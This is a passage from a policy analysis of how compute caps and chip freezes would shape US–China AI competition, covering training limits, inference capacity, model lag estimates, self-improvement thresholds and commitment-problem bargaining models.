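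Gundlach and colleagues found that developers with more compute also gain more from some new model designs. They trained small models of old and new designs and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. Compared with the LSTM, the main design for language before 2017, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute for an easy target and a twenty-ninth for a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they put the Transformer's advantage at 352-fold. Most other changes gave a modest gain regardless of scale. By their estimate, two changes whose gains depended on scale produced 88% of the progress they could explain, measured logarithmically, and developers with small budgets got much less from the same ideas.

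This is a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and leading models have hundreds of billions or more. But if the finding holds at that scale, a Chinese developer at a per-run limit would gain as much from a scale-dependent method as an American one. Under a freeze on national chip stocks, American runs would be seven times as large as Chinese runs of the same length, so the same method would help American developers more and the gap in effective compute could exceed seven to one.

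The paper also argues that limits on compute could substantially slow progress in methods, because researchers under a cap might never notice a method that works well only in very large runs. If so, the growth rates in the table above are too high for a strict limit, since researchers achieved them while training runs were growing several-fold a year.

A country with more chips could still run more experiments. If each country in the run-time example gave a fifth of its chips to research, seven million chips would allow about 1,770 experiments a year of 10²⁵ FLOP each, and one million would allow about 250. Seven times as many experiments would bring less than seven times as much progress, because research teams duplicate each other's work and try the most promising ideas first. If progress rose with the square root of the number of experiments, the country with more chips would make about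 2.6 times as much progress.

Discoveries also spread between companies. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed only five and took the other 12 from outside. A Chinese company at the limit could stay fairly close to American companies by copying their methods, provided they published them or failed to keep them secret. American companies publish less than they used to, and a per-run cap might make them more secretive still, because better methods would be one of the few ways left to build a better model.

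AI systems that do research themselves could make the number of chips matter much more. Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which is close to the situation under a freeze. In the model, this requires each doubling of research effort to make AI at least twice as efficient, so that the same chips can do the work of enough additional researchers to double the effort again. AI also has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that people do not become the bottleneck. The central estimate is that efficiency rises by a factor of 2.1 per doubling, barely above the required 2. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability.

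A country with a seventh of the chips would face the same conditions in this model, but it would start with a seventh as many automated researchers. If progress accelerated, freezing chip stocks at 7:1 could let the American lead in ability grow quickly. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest possible bottlenecks. If experiments are the bottleneck, progress under a freeze would be slower in both countries, though the country with more chips could still run more experiments.

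Scher and colleagues would prevent this by banning research that advances toward superintelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, and they would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also confirm that permitted training runs used only approved methods. The ban would stop the ceiling from rising and deprive the country with more chips of much of its research advantage. But each government would have to let the other question its leading scientists, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

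## Computing power for running models, which a training cap leaves free

The United States and China could have equally good models under a per-run training limit while one country had seven times as many chips to run them on. That country could use the extra chips to serve more customers, run more AI agents and give each model longer to reason about a problem, all without breaking the limit.

### The "virtual employees" argument

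*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research organization RAND, predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year and argued that this would matter less than people feared. It compared compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with one production line can match the flagship product of a rival with ten, but it cannot make as many units, spread its fixed costs as widely or try as many new products. Likewise, China could find enough chips for an important training run but too few to use the resulting model across its economy.

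The commentary described AI systems as "virtual employees" who do the work of remote colleagues. The number an economy can employ depends on its compute, so the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, could employ about ten times as many, in fields from logistics to AI research.

The tenfold figure was rough even then, because a chart in the same commentary gives the United States 77% of compute and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. By most counts, the ratio has not changed much since. The prediction about models was less accurate. In April 2026, the Brookings testimony still put the best Chinese models several months or more behind, so the United States has not yet had to rely on its chips alone.

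Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used shipments of high-bandwidth memory to project how many chips the industry could make from 2025 through 2027. Those chips could run enough top-tier agents to supply the weekly hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, about as many as four full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If the United States got 72% of the chips and China 10%, their shares since 2022, the American chips would supply the hours of about 100 million to 500 million workers and the Chinese chips those of 14 million to 70 million.

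Hours are a poor measure of output, though, because agents can work much faster than people and the quality of their work varies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Epoch researchers gave six models real tasks from their own jobs in November, and that none met the institute's standard for an employee. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest models on Epoch's capabilities index.

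The choice of model can matter more than the number of chips. Li and Bye calculate that the same hardware running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, could supply as many hours of work as 8 billion workers, 11 to 57 times as many as with the top models. A tenth of the chips would then supply the hours of 800 million workers, more than the American share would with top models. But the DeepSeek agents would get less done per hour, and American companies could run them too. If both countries used the same model, the one with more chips would have more agents.

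### Seven to one, with equal models

In this example, with invented numbers, both countries have the same model. China has 1 million chips and the United States has 7 million, and each chip can run five agents.

| What is measured | China | United States | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at work, with unlimited demand | 5 million | 35 million | 7 times |
| Agents at work, with demand for 15 million in each country | 5 million | 15 million | 3 times |
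| Chance of solving a hard problem, with one attempt or seven | 10% | 52% | 5.2 times |
| Days for a project with 60 days of laboratory work | 130 | 70 | 1.9 times as fast |
| Drug candidates tested, when laboratories can test 50 | 50 | 50 | None |

Only the first row has the full ratio. Answering customers' questions, translating documents and writing routine programs come close to it, because one agent's work hardly depends on another's. In the second row, American companies run out of useful work at home, but they could use the idle chips to serve foreign customers or let each agent think longer.

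The third row assumes that each attempt has a 10% chance of success and that a computer can recognize a correct answer. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance for each attempt. With a 50% chance per attempt, seven attempts raise the total to 99%, which is only twice as good as one. The formula also assumes that attempts fail independently. If all seven agents misunderstand the problem in the same way, the extra six are useless.

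In the fourth row, the project needs 70 days of computing on China's chips and 10 on America's, but the laboratory work takes 60 days in both countries. In the last row, American agents could propose seven times as many drugs, but no more would be tested, although the agents might choose better candidates. Data can set a similar limit. After a million agents had read a hospital's records, a second million would find little new information in them.

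For now, chips seem to be scarcer than useful work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough proxies for demand were growing about tenfold. American companies are short of chips too, and Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their allowances faster at peak hours, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Li and Bye think demand might still grow too slowly to use all the chips on order, leaving a glut of agents and moving both countries toward the second row.

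### What longer reasoning costs and buys

Long tasks take especially large amounts of computing power. Before a model writes each new token (a word or piece of a word), it has to fetch stored information about all the tokens it has already read and written, so longer tasks put more load on the chip's memory. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's latest chips in use at the end of 2025 could together write 20 billion tokens a second for inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for inputs of 128,000. By that estimate, a token written late in a long programming job takes 40 times as much capacity as one in a short conversation.

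A chip shortage would therefore limit a country most in running long jobs for agents. Huawei's shortage of memory makes these jobs harder for China to run.

Better results can justify the expense, as they did with the switch to reasoning models. In the MirrorCode benchmark, models work for weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best score was 56% in July. That score doesn't show how much better the model did with weeks of work than it would have done in a day.

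Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The same method failed on Chrome. At about $1,000 per attack, a government with seven times its rival's compute could search seven times as many programs for weaknesses to attack or repair.

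In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel will bring dramatic gains in ability. If Naam is right, seven times the chips would still do seven times as much routine work but would help much less with problems that a single agent cannot solve.

### How AI companies divide their compute

A limit on training runs would affect a small part of a developer's computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on all research and development with the cost of training the models they released.

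| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (China) | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (China) | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively less on experiments, because they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai does not.

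None of these figures includes the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of Anthropic's projections that the company spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. If final training runs took the same share of R&D compute at Anthropic as at the other three companies, they accounted for 6% to 14% of its total compute spending. The share is probably lower for the United States as a whole, since Epoch AI estimates that the five American developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

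### Where training ends and inference begins

A treaty that limited training and left inference free would have to distinguish the two, and developers increasingly train models by running them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. Models also produce training data for other models by writing text and solving problems.

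AI agents are also doing more of the research. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices customers pay. A year at that rate would multiply use by about 4,000, so the pace cannot last long, but inference is already an important input to AI research.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical way to separate running models from training them. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry text for customers but not the much larger streams of numbers that chips exchange during training. They also recommend early work on chips that can only run models.

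But practice attempts and generated training data are text too, so the isolated groups could write training material all year and send it over their slow connections to a permitted training site. Those connections would hinder reinforcement learning more, because the site would have to keep sending back updated copies of the model, and a trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed. Scher and Thiergart focus on the main training run but say that agreements may eventually have to cover post-training or inference.

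Suppose a treaty limits the main training run to 10²⁷ FLOP but exempts the compute used to produce model output. Both countries train a model at the limit, then use a tenth of their chips for a year to generate practice attempts and training data for it. That is 100,000 chips in China and 700,000 in America. At the speed assumed earlier for training, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip, China adds 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and America adds 8.8 × 10²⁷, which brings the totals to 2.3 × 10²⁷ and 9.8 × 10²⁷. The American model then has more than four times as much compute behind it, although the treaty treats the two models as equal. An operation used for practice may improve a model more or less than one used in the main run.

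The choice of rule would move the advantage from one country to the other:

| What the treaty limits | Likely effect if the United States has seven times as many chips |
|---|---|
| Only the main training run | The United States can improve its models further with practice and generated data |
| Training plus the model output used for it | Models stay closer, but Chinese developers lose some of the benefit of distillation |
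| AI agents doing AI research as well | The United States loses much of its research advantage, if inspectors can enforce the rule |
| All AI chips, under an equal ceiling both countries can reach | The United States also loses its advantage in running models |
| All AI chips except those that can only run models | The advantage goes to the country that can obtain more of the exempt chips |

A limit on AI research by agents would be the hardest of these to enforce. An agent that repairs an AI developer's training program does much the same work as one that repairs a bank's payment system, and an inspector might have to read both companies' code to tell the two jobs apart. Exempting customer service would also tempt developers to relabel their research as customer service.

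An exemption for inference-only chips might suit China, because Huawei's chips come closer to Nvidia's in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run some popular models. But Nvidia's suppliers could also make exempt chips, and they have far more memory to put in them.

### Cheap, open models and wide use

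China might also make up for its shortage of chips by getting more people to use its models. Kyle Chan argued in the Brookings testimony that Chinese policymakers care less about building an AI that can do everything a person can than about putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and schools. Chinese developers have worked hard to make their models cheap to run. Many use only part of the network for each token, and some store their parameters as 4-bit numbers, which take up less memory. American companies use similar methods, but Chinese companies need them more.

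Many Chinese developers also let anyone download their models. Chan reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that developers had based more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. Airbnb's chief executive said the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called fast, capable and inexpensive.

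Use inside China is also very large. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) put it at more than 500 trillion tokens a day in June, or about 5.8 billion a second. Google had reported 1.2 billion a second across all its services. The Chinese figure exceeds the estimate of about 5 billion a second for the whole world that Epoch AI cited in May, so the two counts must differ in date or method and cannot be used to estimate China's share of world use. A token from a small model also takes much less computing than one from a large model.

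Chinese open models can spread without Chinese chips, because whoever downloads a model supplies the hardware. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services are helping Chinese models spread this way. The November rule on rented chips would not stop this, because it concerns Chinese customers. A national stock cap would not stop it either, because if an American company ran Qwen in Virginia, the chips would count toward the American ceiling.

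This offsets China's disadvantage in reaching users much more than its disadvantage in virtual employees. Airbnb's agent works for Airbnb even if Alibaba trained it. The cloud company earns the rental fee, and Alibaba may earn nothing from the download, though it gains influence over what developers build and may gain future customers. Chan noted that American companies earn far more direct revenue from their models. China still needs to own or rent chips to run millions of agents in its own economy.

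China is clearly short of computing power for running models. *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026) reports an analysis that found restricted access to advanced chips to be the largest cost burden on producing tokens in China. *The AI token takeover in China* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Chinese companies must choose between raising prices to ration scarce computing power and cutting them to win users.

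Some Chinese chips also stand idle. Liang (2026) blames incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers for the underuse of lower- and mid-tier capacity (*China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*). Speakers at an industry meeting in Shanghai in November described the same mix of surplus and shortage (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*). If Chinese engineers fixed these problems, China could run more agents without adding chips, and no cap on the stock of chips would forbid that. The engineers would have a strong reason to try if the cap counted idle chips.

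Physical industry may be China's best chance to get more out of each chip. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and China already has suppliers for the batteries, motors and sensors they need. Chan expects American robotics companies to struggle to match that scale, though he considers Waymo and Tesla the leaders in self-driving cars. A sevenfold advantage in chips would be worth much less where factories and robots limit output more than reasoning does.

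The strategy also depends on Chinese models staying close to the best American ones, since customers might not accept a much weaker model even for free. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes how Washington and American AI companies are clamping down on the methods Chinese developers have used to keep up. A per-run limit would make it easier for Chinese developers to stay close, provided it also covered practice and generated data, which American developers could otherwise use to keep improving their models.

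## What a lead is worth once progress stops at a ceiling

Once both countries have models at the same ceiling, neither can train a better one without breaking the rules or finding a better method. But one country can still be ahead in other ways, such as having reached the ceiling earlier or making more use of AI in its companies and armed forces.

Suppose American developers reach the ceiling in January and Chinese developers in September. From September their best models are equally good, but Americans may keep some of what they gained during the eight-month head start, such as customers won, software repaired or weapons designed. Either country could lead in using AI. A hospital in either country that ignored the models in January may still be ignoring them in September, and the country with more chips can still run more copies. Bauschard points out that one country can lead in model capability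 while the other leads in use. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The 2.7% American lead that Chinese newspapers often quote comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 the top-rated American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top-rated Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the Chinese score.

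This percentage means very little. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

With a difference of 39 points, the higher-rated model has a 56% chance of winning a matchup. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, that chance would stay the same, but the percentage gap between the ratings would shrink to 1.6%. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

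Other percentages are no easier to interpret. According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June and called it a record low. Stanford's figure for March, however, was less than half that. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported another record low, of around 3%.

Estimates in months are more useful. Researchers find the earlier American model that a Chinese model matches and count the time between the two releases. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that from 2023 to December 2025 Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and always by between four and 14 months.

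The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Its counterpart, UK AISI, compared open-weight models with closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 applied Epoch AI's method to preliminary results for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July.

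| Chinese model | Ability tested | Months behind | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | General | About 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 | CAISI and UK AISI |
| Kimi K3 | General | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |

The gap seems to have narrowed in the first half of 2026. In British tests in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind. The gap may be widening again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months caused by export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

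On the hardest work, American models still lead Chinese ones by a wide margin. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked Kimi K3 to write attacks on 41 vulnerable versions of the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It never gained full control, while the strongest American models did 20 times on average. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on 206 very difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, while no Chinese model scored above 10.1%.

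The lags in the table measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Under a ceiling, how long China would need to reach the current American level matters more. scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in late December 2026, almost nine months after its announcement in April. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave 11 months. By this estimate, if both countries had stopped at the level of Mythos Preview, the American lead in ability would have lasted a little under a year.

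### How a sevenfold compute gap shrinks to a few months

Some of the compute gap doesn't show up in test scores because the tests are too easy. On three high-school mathematics tests, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored within three points of Mythos Preview, and higher on one. Both models got nearly everything right. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1. The average gap over all four tests is about 10 points, which overstates the difference in mathematics and greatly understates it in programming.

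Even a perfect test would show a modest lag, because the compute behind the best models grows so fast. With training compute growing about fivefold a year and methods improving almost threefold, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. A country that trains with a fraction of its rival's compute, using equally good methods, is then behind by

months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

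For a ratio of seven and growth of 15, this gives 8.6 months, close to the upper end of the measured lags.

A freeze on chip stocks would lengthen that lead. With compute fixed, Chinese developers could reach the level Americans had already reached only by improving their methods. If methods still improved threefold a year, closing the same sevenfold gap would take 21 months, more than twice as long as before, even though the gap in ability would be no wider. A per-run limit that both countries could reach would instead shrink the lead to zero.

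Chinese developers have sometimes done much better than the formula predicts. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 120 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later, though Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Grok speculative. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the index and Kimi 145.1, with overlapping margins of error.

Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that Washington prefers to blame distillation for the narrowing gap, but analysts also credit greater efficiency. In the Brookings testimony, Kyle Chan argued that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese researchers have made real innovations, which American researchers recognize.

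The published comparison probably understates the American lead a little. American companies hold back some of their strongest models for safety or legal reasons, and Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Public tests also don't measure what a model costs to run. scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than its American rivals, so it would need more chips to do the same work.

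### The case that a lead lasts

A lead of nine months would matter a great deal if AI made the leader faster at improving AI. Rhodium Group describes this feedback, called recursive self-improvement, as a spectrum. It runs from using AI to write code and run chips more efficiently, which developers have done for years, to models building their successors without human help, which is not yet possible but may be near. Anthropic and many supporters of tight chip controls believe the United States has limited time to use its compute lead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, has treated AI that improves AI as another step in ordinary progress.

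In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme outcome a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a technological or other advantage large enough for its owner to dominate the world completely. He argued that the leading project's chance of getting one depends on how its head start compares with the speed of the transition to superintelligence. A rival nine months behind is practically level if the transition takes decades, but if it takes weeks, the leader could finish before that rival has begun.

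An eight-month lead gives a country a larger advantage when AI progress is faster. Suppose the amount of research a country's AI systems can do doubles every year. A leader eight months ahead can then do 1.6 times as much research as the follower. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same lead lets it do 16 times as much, and at one month, 256 times as much.

Wealth could add to the lead, because the company with the best model attracts customers, and their money pays for chips and researchers. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, argued in 2025 that AI might let one country outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone, because accelerating growth favors whoever starts first. A cap on national chip stocks would weaken this effect, since the leader could not spend its profits on more chips, while a per-run limit would leave it largely intact.

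A military advantage might last if the leader used it to stop its rival from catching up. Cyberattacks are the most plausible early case, because they need few factories. A country whose models find software weaknesses months before its rival's models do could repair its own systems and break into its rival's. It might then sabotage the rival's data centers or steal its new methods. This worry is more than theoretical, given the results for Kimi K3.

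### The case that rivals catch up

To dominate China, the United States would also have to prevent nuclear retaliation. China has hundreds of warheads, some on submarines. AI might help find the submarines or disrupt launch orders, but a president would need to be very confident that it had found them all. New sensors and interceptors would take years to build even with perfect designs.

America had a lead of this kind when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. It did not use those four years to stop the Soviet program. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders did not want another world war. A lead in AI would likewise be decisive only if the government were willing to use it before it expired.

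Imitation shortens the time a leader has to use its lead. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. This gap is between open and closed models rather than between countries, but China makes many of the leading open ones. Anyone who downloads such a model gets its abilities without repeating the research. A leader that kept its best models secret would slow imitators but earn less from customers.

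Adoption also takes time. Economic historian Paul David showed that American factories got little extra productivity from electricity until about 40 years after the first power stations opened in the 1880s. Owners first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, built a theory of great-power competition on cases like this. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that spreading a general-purpose technology across the whole economy matters more than inventing it or dominating the new industry that makes it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers by spreading machine tools and interchangeable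 parts through many industries. A century later, Japan was ahead in memory chips and consumer electronics, but Americans put computers to wider use. In both cases, Ding gives much of the credit to schools and universities that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

If AI follows the same pattern, being eight months late to the best model will matter little in a process that lasts decades. Beijing seems to be making a similar bet. JPMorganChase describes the US as betting that frontier ability will bring an unassailable advantage, and China as betting that adoption, scale and physical systems will matter more.

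But Ding's theory does not imply that China will win. In earlier research, Ding found that China ranked much lower at spreading new technologies through its economy than at producing them, and concluded that other analysts had overestimated its power. China may have improved since then, but the wide use of Chinese models doesn't prove it, because wide use doesn't show that businesses have become more productive.

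AI might also spread faster than electricity did. A company that can hire an AI agent much as it hires a remote worker has less to rebuild, and the agent could help reorganize the company. AI might also help train the engineers needed to adopt it, which the historical technologies Ding studied did not do. This difference is the best reason to doubt that old patterns will hold, and it becomes stronger as AI does more of the work by itself.

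### Below and above self-improvement

The height of the ceiling largely determines which of these cases is the better guide. The table uses invented numbers for how much research each country's AI can do. The threshold is the point at which AI can largely build its successors, and the leader's research capacity there is set to 1. Capacity doubles every 12 months below the threshold and every two months above it. The follower takes the same path eight months later. A low ceiling stops both countries at 1, just short of self-improvement, and a high one stops them at 64.

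| Months after the leader reaches 1 | Low ceiling: leader / follower | Ratio | High ceiling: leader / follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 0.63 | 1.6 | 1 / 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 16 / 1 | 16 |
| 12 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 64 / 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 64 / 16 | 4 |
| 20 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 64 / 64 | 1 |

Under the low ceiling, the leader is never more than 1.6 times ahead, and the follower catches up in eight months. People still do most of the inventing and adapting, so Ding's cases should be a reasonable guide. Over the following decade, the advantage would go to the country that used the same models more widely and had the chips to run them.

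That weakens the Chinese fear of permanent inferiority, provided Chinese developers can reach the limit. Under a freeze at 7:1, they could not reach it for some time. It also weakens the American fear, because the United States would be giving up a lead of only a few months, in models that cannot yet put it beyond competitors' reach. Part of that lead would still be valuable. Today's models are presumably below the threshold, and the best American ones can already take over software that Kimi K3 cannot.

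Under the high ceiling, the follower also catches up, but only after 20 months, and for four of those months the leader can do 16 times as much research. This assumes that the leader does nothing to prevent it. Before the follower catches up, the leader might develop cyber weapons its rival could not detect, or methods that raise the ceiling again. The follower could catch up more slowly than the table shows if it had fewer chips for automated research, or faster if it stole the leader's model.

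Under a high ceiling, each country would therefore have good reason to fear being second. Chinese officials would expect American companies, with seven times the compute, to cross the threshold first, and China might never get the chance to catch up. American officials would fear that any delay that let China cross first could mean permanent defeat, so they would be much less willing to trade a lead of months for a promise of eventual equality.

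A more serious objection for Washington is that the low ceiling makes a lead less valuable only while the cap lasts. If both countries waited just below the threshold until the cap ended, the United States would have lost its lead in ability just before the stage at which it could matter most. It would then have to rely on its larger stock of chips to cross the threshold first.

Negotiators would also have trouble knowing whether a cap was low enough to prevent AI from improving itself. Nobody knows how much compute self-improvement requires, and better methods could make it possible within a fixed limit. Rhodium Group judges that full self-improvement may be near, which suggests that even a cap at today's level might not hold back progress for long.

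## Why neither side can promise not to use a later advantage

Before signing a cap, China might want the United States to promise not to exploit its extra chips while the cap lasted. The United States might want China to promise not to race ahead when the cap ended. Both promises could be sincere, but the country that came out stronger would have less reason to keep its word, and no court could force it to. A government that expects to become weaker therefore has reason to doubt the other's promise, a situation political scientists call a commitment problem.

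### Two accounts of why shifts in power are dangerous

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski introduced power transition theory in a 1958 book. In the encyclopedia entry *Power Transition*, Organski bases the theory on countries industrializing at different times. Each gains power quickly while it industrializes and more slowly once its economy matures. Newcomers become dissatisfied with the place the established powers allow them and ask for more wealth and influence. In the past, some went to war when they did not get enough. Organski says they usually did so as they approached the leader's power but before they equaled it. *The War Ledger*, by Organski and Jacek Kugler, argues that the difference in growth rates between the dominant country and its challenger explains major wars better than the balance of power does.

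If Organski is right that peace is safest when the leading country is far ahead, a freeze that preserved a large American lead would be stabilizing, although it would also give China more reason to be dissatisfied. Organski did not treat war as inevitable. Kim and Gates (2015) note in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* that he foresaw China's rise in 1958 but was cautious about predicting a war with the United States. He also thought automation might give mature industrial countries another burst of power and keep them ahead for longer, which is roughly what Washington now hopes AI will do.

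In the bargaining account of war, fighting is destructive, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to lie about it, or they may be unable to commit to the settlement. In the second case, a declining state may attack even though it does not expect its rival ever to attack it, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger.

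Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Austria and Germany feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, and Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid being attacked. But once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue that policy anyway, because Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks this made Berlin more willing to risk war, but not that it alone caused the First World War.

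In the bargaining account, the problem can arise even when both governments understand each other perfectly and neither is greedy, whereas Organski's theory needs a resentful challenger. The problem also depends on how large and fast the shift in power is, rather than on how close the two sides are to equality. The same country can play different roles in the two accounts. Writers who compare China with Germany a century ago usually mean a rising Germany challenging Britain, but in Fearon's example Germany was losing ground to Russia.

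### A bargain over two periods

In a simple version of the bargaining account, two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and one of them is declining. It can contest the division now, which might mean war, but could also mean rejecting a cap and racing. If it contests now, it wins both prizes with probability p₁, so it expects 2p₁. If it waits, its rival can offer at most the whole first prize. In the second period the rival will offer only about p₂, which is what the declining state could then expect from a contest. A contest costs the same in either period, so the cost cancels out. The declining state contests now when

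2p₁ > 1 + p₂

The last two rows of the table apply the model to a weaker state. In the last row, its rival can hand over only 0.4 of the first prize, so 0.4 replaces the 1 in the formula.

| Chance now (p₁) | Chance later (p₂) | Most the rival can concede now | Value of contesting now | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Contest |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | Accept the bargain |
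| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | Accept the bargain |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Contest |

The contest in the first row is wasteful. If the declining state took all of the first prize and 0.6 of the second, it would get the same 1.6 without the losses of a contest, and its rival would avoid those losses too. But in the second period it could win only 0.3 by contesting, so the rival would have no reason to leave it 0.6. In the second row, it could expect 0.7 by contesting later, so it does not have to rely on the rival's goodwill.

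The model assumes that both sides know the probabilities, are neutral about risk and care equally about the two periods, and that the winner of a contest takes everything from then on. It also assumes that the stronger side can hand over the whole first prize. This is the most doubtful assumption for AI, since Washington could hardly give Beijing the benefits of a year's lead. As the last two rows show, a weak state that would accept a generous offer may choose a contest, despite poor odds, if its rival can offer little.

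Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalizes the argument. Bargaining is bound to fail when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, the difference between what there is to divide and what the two sides could secure by force. In one of Powell's examples, power shifts once, the future has no end, and the declining state makes the offers. If both sides are very patient, it fights when

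fall in its chance of winning × (1 − d) > d

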